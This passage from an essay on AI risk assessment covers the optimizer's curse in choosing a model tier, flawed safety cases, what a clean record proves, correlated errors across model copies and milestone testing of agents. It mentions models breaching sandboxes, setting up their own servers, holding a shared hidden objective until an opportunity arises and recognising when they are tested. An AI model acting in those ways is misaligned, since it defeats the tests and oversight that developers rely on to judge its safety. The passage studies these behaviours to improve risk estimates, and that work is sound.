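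The result holds the mean fixed, but a new model that people understand less well will usually have a higher mean as well as a wider spread, so the result is not a reason to prefer poorly understood models.

### Choosing the tier that looks safest

Even if a developer's estimates are right on average, its estimate for the option it chooses will tend to be too optimistic. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens when people pick the option with the best estimated value, because that option is often one whose error happened to be favourable.

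*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, either too good or exactly right. The chosen option's estimate is at least as good as the truly best option's estimate, which is right on average. The truly best option's real value is, in turn, at least as good as the chosen option's real value.

If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors, the best estimate is too good by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too good by 1.54. If three tiers have the same true hazard per unit of research, excluding background hazard, and estimates are typically off by a factor of three, the lowest estimate will be about 2.5 times too low. A developer that compared ten equally hazardous combinations of tier and safeguards would pick one whose estimate was more than five times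 too low.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives the bias as 0.54 standard deviations when each option is one standard deviation better than the next. If hazards differ threefold from one tier to the next and estimates are typically off by a factor of three, the estimate for the chosen tier would be too low by a factor of about 1.8, and the developer would pick the right tier 73 percent of the time. Errors shared by all the tiers also weaken the curse because they don't favour any one tier, but they may make every estimate wrong in the same direction.

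*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A developer that keeps adjusting its safeguards until a small test shows little misconduct would underestimate misconduct for the same reason.

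Retesting the chosen option on new questions removes this bias on average. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough, although individual estimates of the improvement were still off by about 6 points.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior beliefs. Suppose a developer expected a hazard of about 0.5 percent a month, an assessment puts it at 0.05 percent, and both numbers are typically off by a factor of three. The combined estimate is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at 0.16 percent. Ben-Haim asks where the prior beliefs should come from, and for a new generation of AI there isn't a good answer. But taking the lowest estimate at face value also requires an assumption, that the developer knew nothing beforehand.

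### Flawed safety arguments

A consultant noticed an error in the simulation behind the original paper on the optimiser's curse. The simulation had put the bias at 0.22 standard deviations in a case where the correct figure was 0.54. Safety cases for AI models can contain similar mistakes.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

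P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

A report might estimate the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Serious flaws aren't rare even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A particle accelerator in New York ran for five years on a safety report that took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without accounting for the fact that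 nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction afterwards.

Suppose a safety case concludes that the newest tier of model has a hazard of 0.02 percent a month instead of 2 percent. If the argument is sound, that tier has a 1.5 percent probability of ruin and is easily the best choice. If a flaw in the argument would mean that the hazard is still 2 percent, the developer should use the newest tier unless the chance of a flaw is above 69 percent. But if a flaw would mean a hazard of 20 percent a month, the middle tier is safer once that chance passes 9 percent. The developer therefore needs to estimate how high the hazard would be if the safety case were wrong, which a safety case may not cover.

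One objection is that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but point out that when an argument puts a risk close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Their reply is strong for a claimed hazard of one in a million a month. It is much weaker for a claimed 2 percent, because correcting a mistake could then move the estimate either way.

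A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first, but arguments written by the same team or the same AI model may share a mistake, like the ten papers in the earlier example. Ord and colleagues also suggest having a separate group try to demonstrate the risk, and checking whether the same reasoning correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A developer can run this check by using the reasoning in its safety case to predict how often a model will breach its sandbox, then counting the breaches.

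### What a clean record proves

If a tier's hazard is h a month, the chance of n months without ruin is e^(−hn). This falls to 5 percent when hn is about 3, so n independent months without ruin rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only hazards above roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer would have to run the middle tier for about 125 years without ruin to show in this way that its hazard is no higher than 0.2 percent a month.

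Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The first question is awkward for AI, since Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its own incidents.

Running many copies of a model may do little to shorten the wait. A thousand copies would build up 1,500 months of operation in six weeks, but the rule requires independent months, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that nobody could look up. Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of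 about 0.91. By the formula used earlier for research results, 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Letting the copies debate made them agree more but barely reduced their shared error.

Those were small models answering estimation questions, so the exact figure probably doesn't carry over to misconduct in a frontier model, but the pattern of errors may be more useful. The copies' errors were correlated because the model tended to get particular questions wrong. On any one question, their remaining errors were independent. Running a thousand copies on the same task therefore adds little to a safety record. Giving them different tasks at least exposes the model to more situations that might set off a fault, but it doesn't help much if the fault is a hidden objective that every copy shares and none will act on until an opportunity arises.

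Using several models helps only partly. In the same experiment, 30 different models would have been equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which would make a company's older tier a poor check on its newer one. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between related and unrelated models, so the effect of sharing a developer is unsettled.

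Clean test results are also weaker evidence when a model can try many times. Testers often split a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own servers, into milestones and start the agent at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what testers can conclude if the agent fails every time. After ten failures at each of four milestones, testers can be 97.5 percent confident that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of finishing the task within 169 milestone attempts, provided every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

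Agents that can leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's did in July, may be closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests can't check this assumption. It may be false for a model that recognises when it is being tested.

### Starting with the safer tier

A developer can learn more about the risk before settling on one tier. In this illustration, two months of hard testing would show whether the three hypothetical tiers are as dangerous as estimated or 30 times worse. The developer runs either the oldest or the middle tier during those two months, then assigns the remaining research to whichever tier is safest.

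| Plan | Ruin if the estimates are right | Ruin if hazards are 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest tier during testing, then the best | 6.0% | 23% |
| Middle tier during testing, then the best | 5.4% | 28% |
| Middle tier throughout, without testing | 5.4% | 41% |

Starting with the oldest tier raises the probability of ruin by about half a percentage point if the risk estimates are right, and lowers it by nearly five points if they are wrong by a factor of thirty. It is the better plan if the chance of such an error is more than about one in ten. Testing matters far more than the choice of starting tier, provided it works and adds no danger of its own.

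Two quiet months of ordinary research wouldn't adequately test the hazard estimate. Even if the true hazard were 30 times the estimate, the middle tier would get through those months without causing ruin 89 percent of the time. The developer would have to learn about the hazard from lesser incidents and from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
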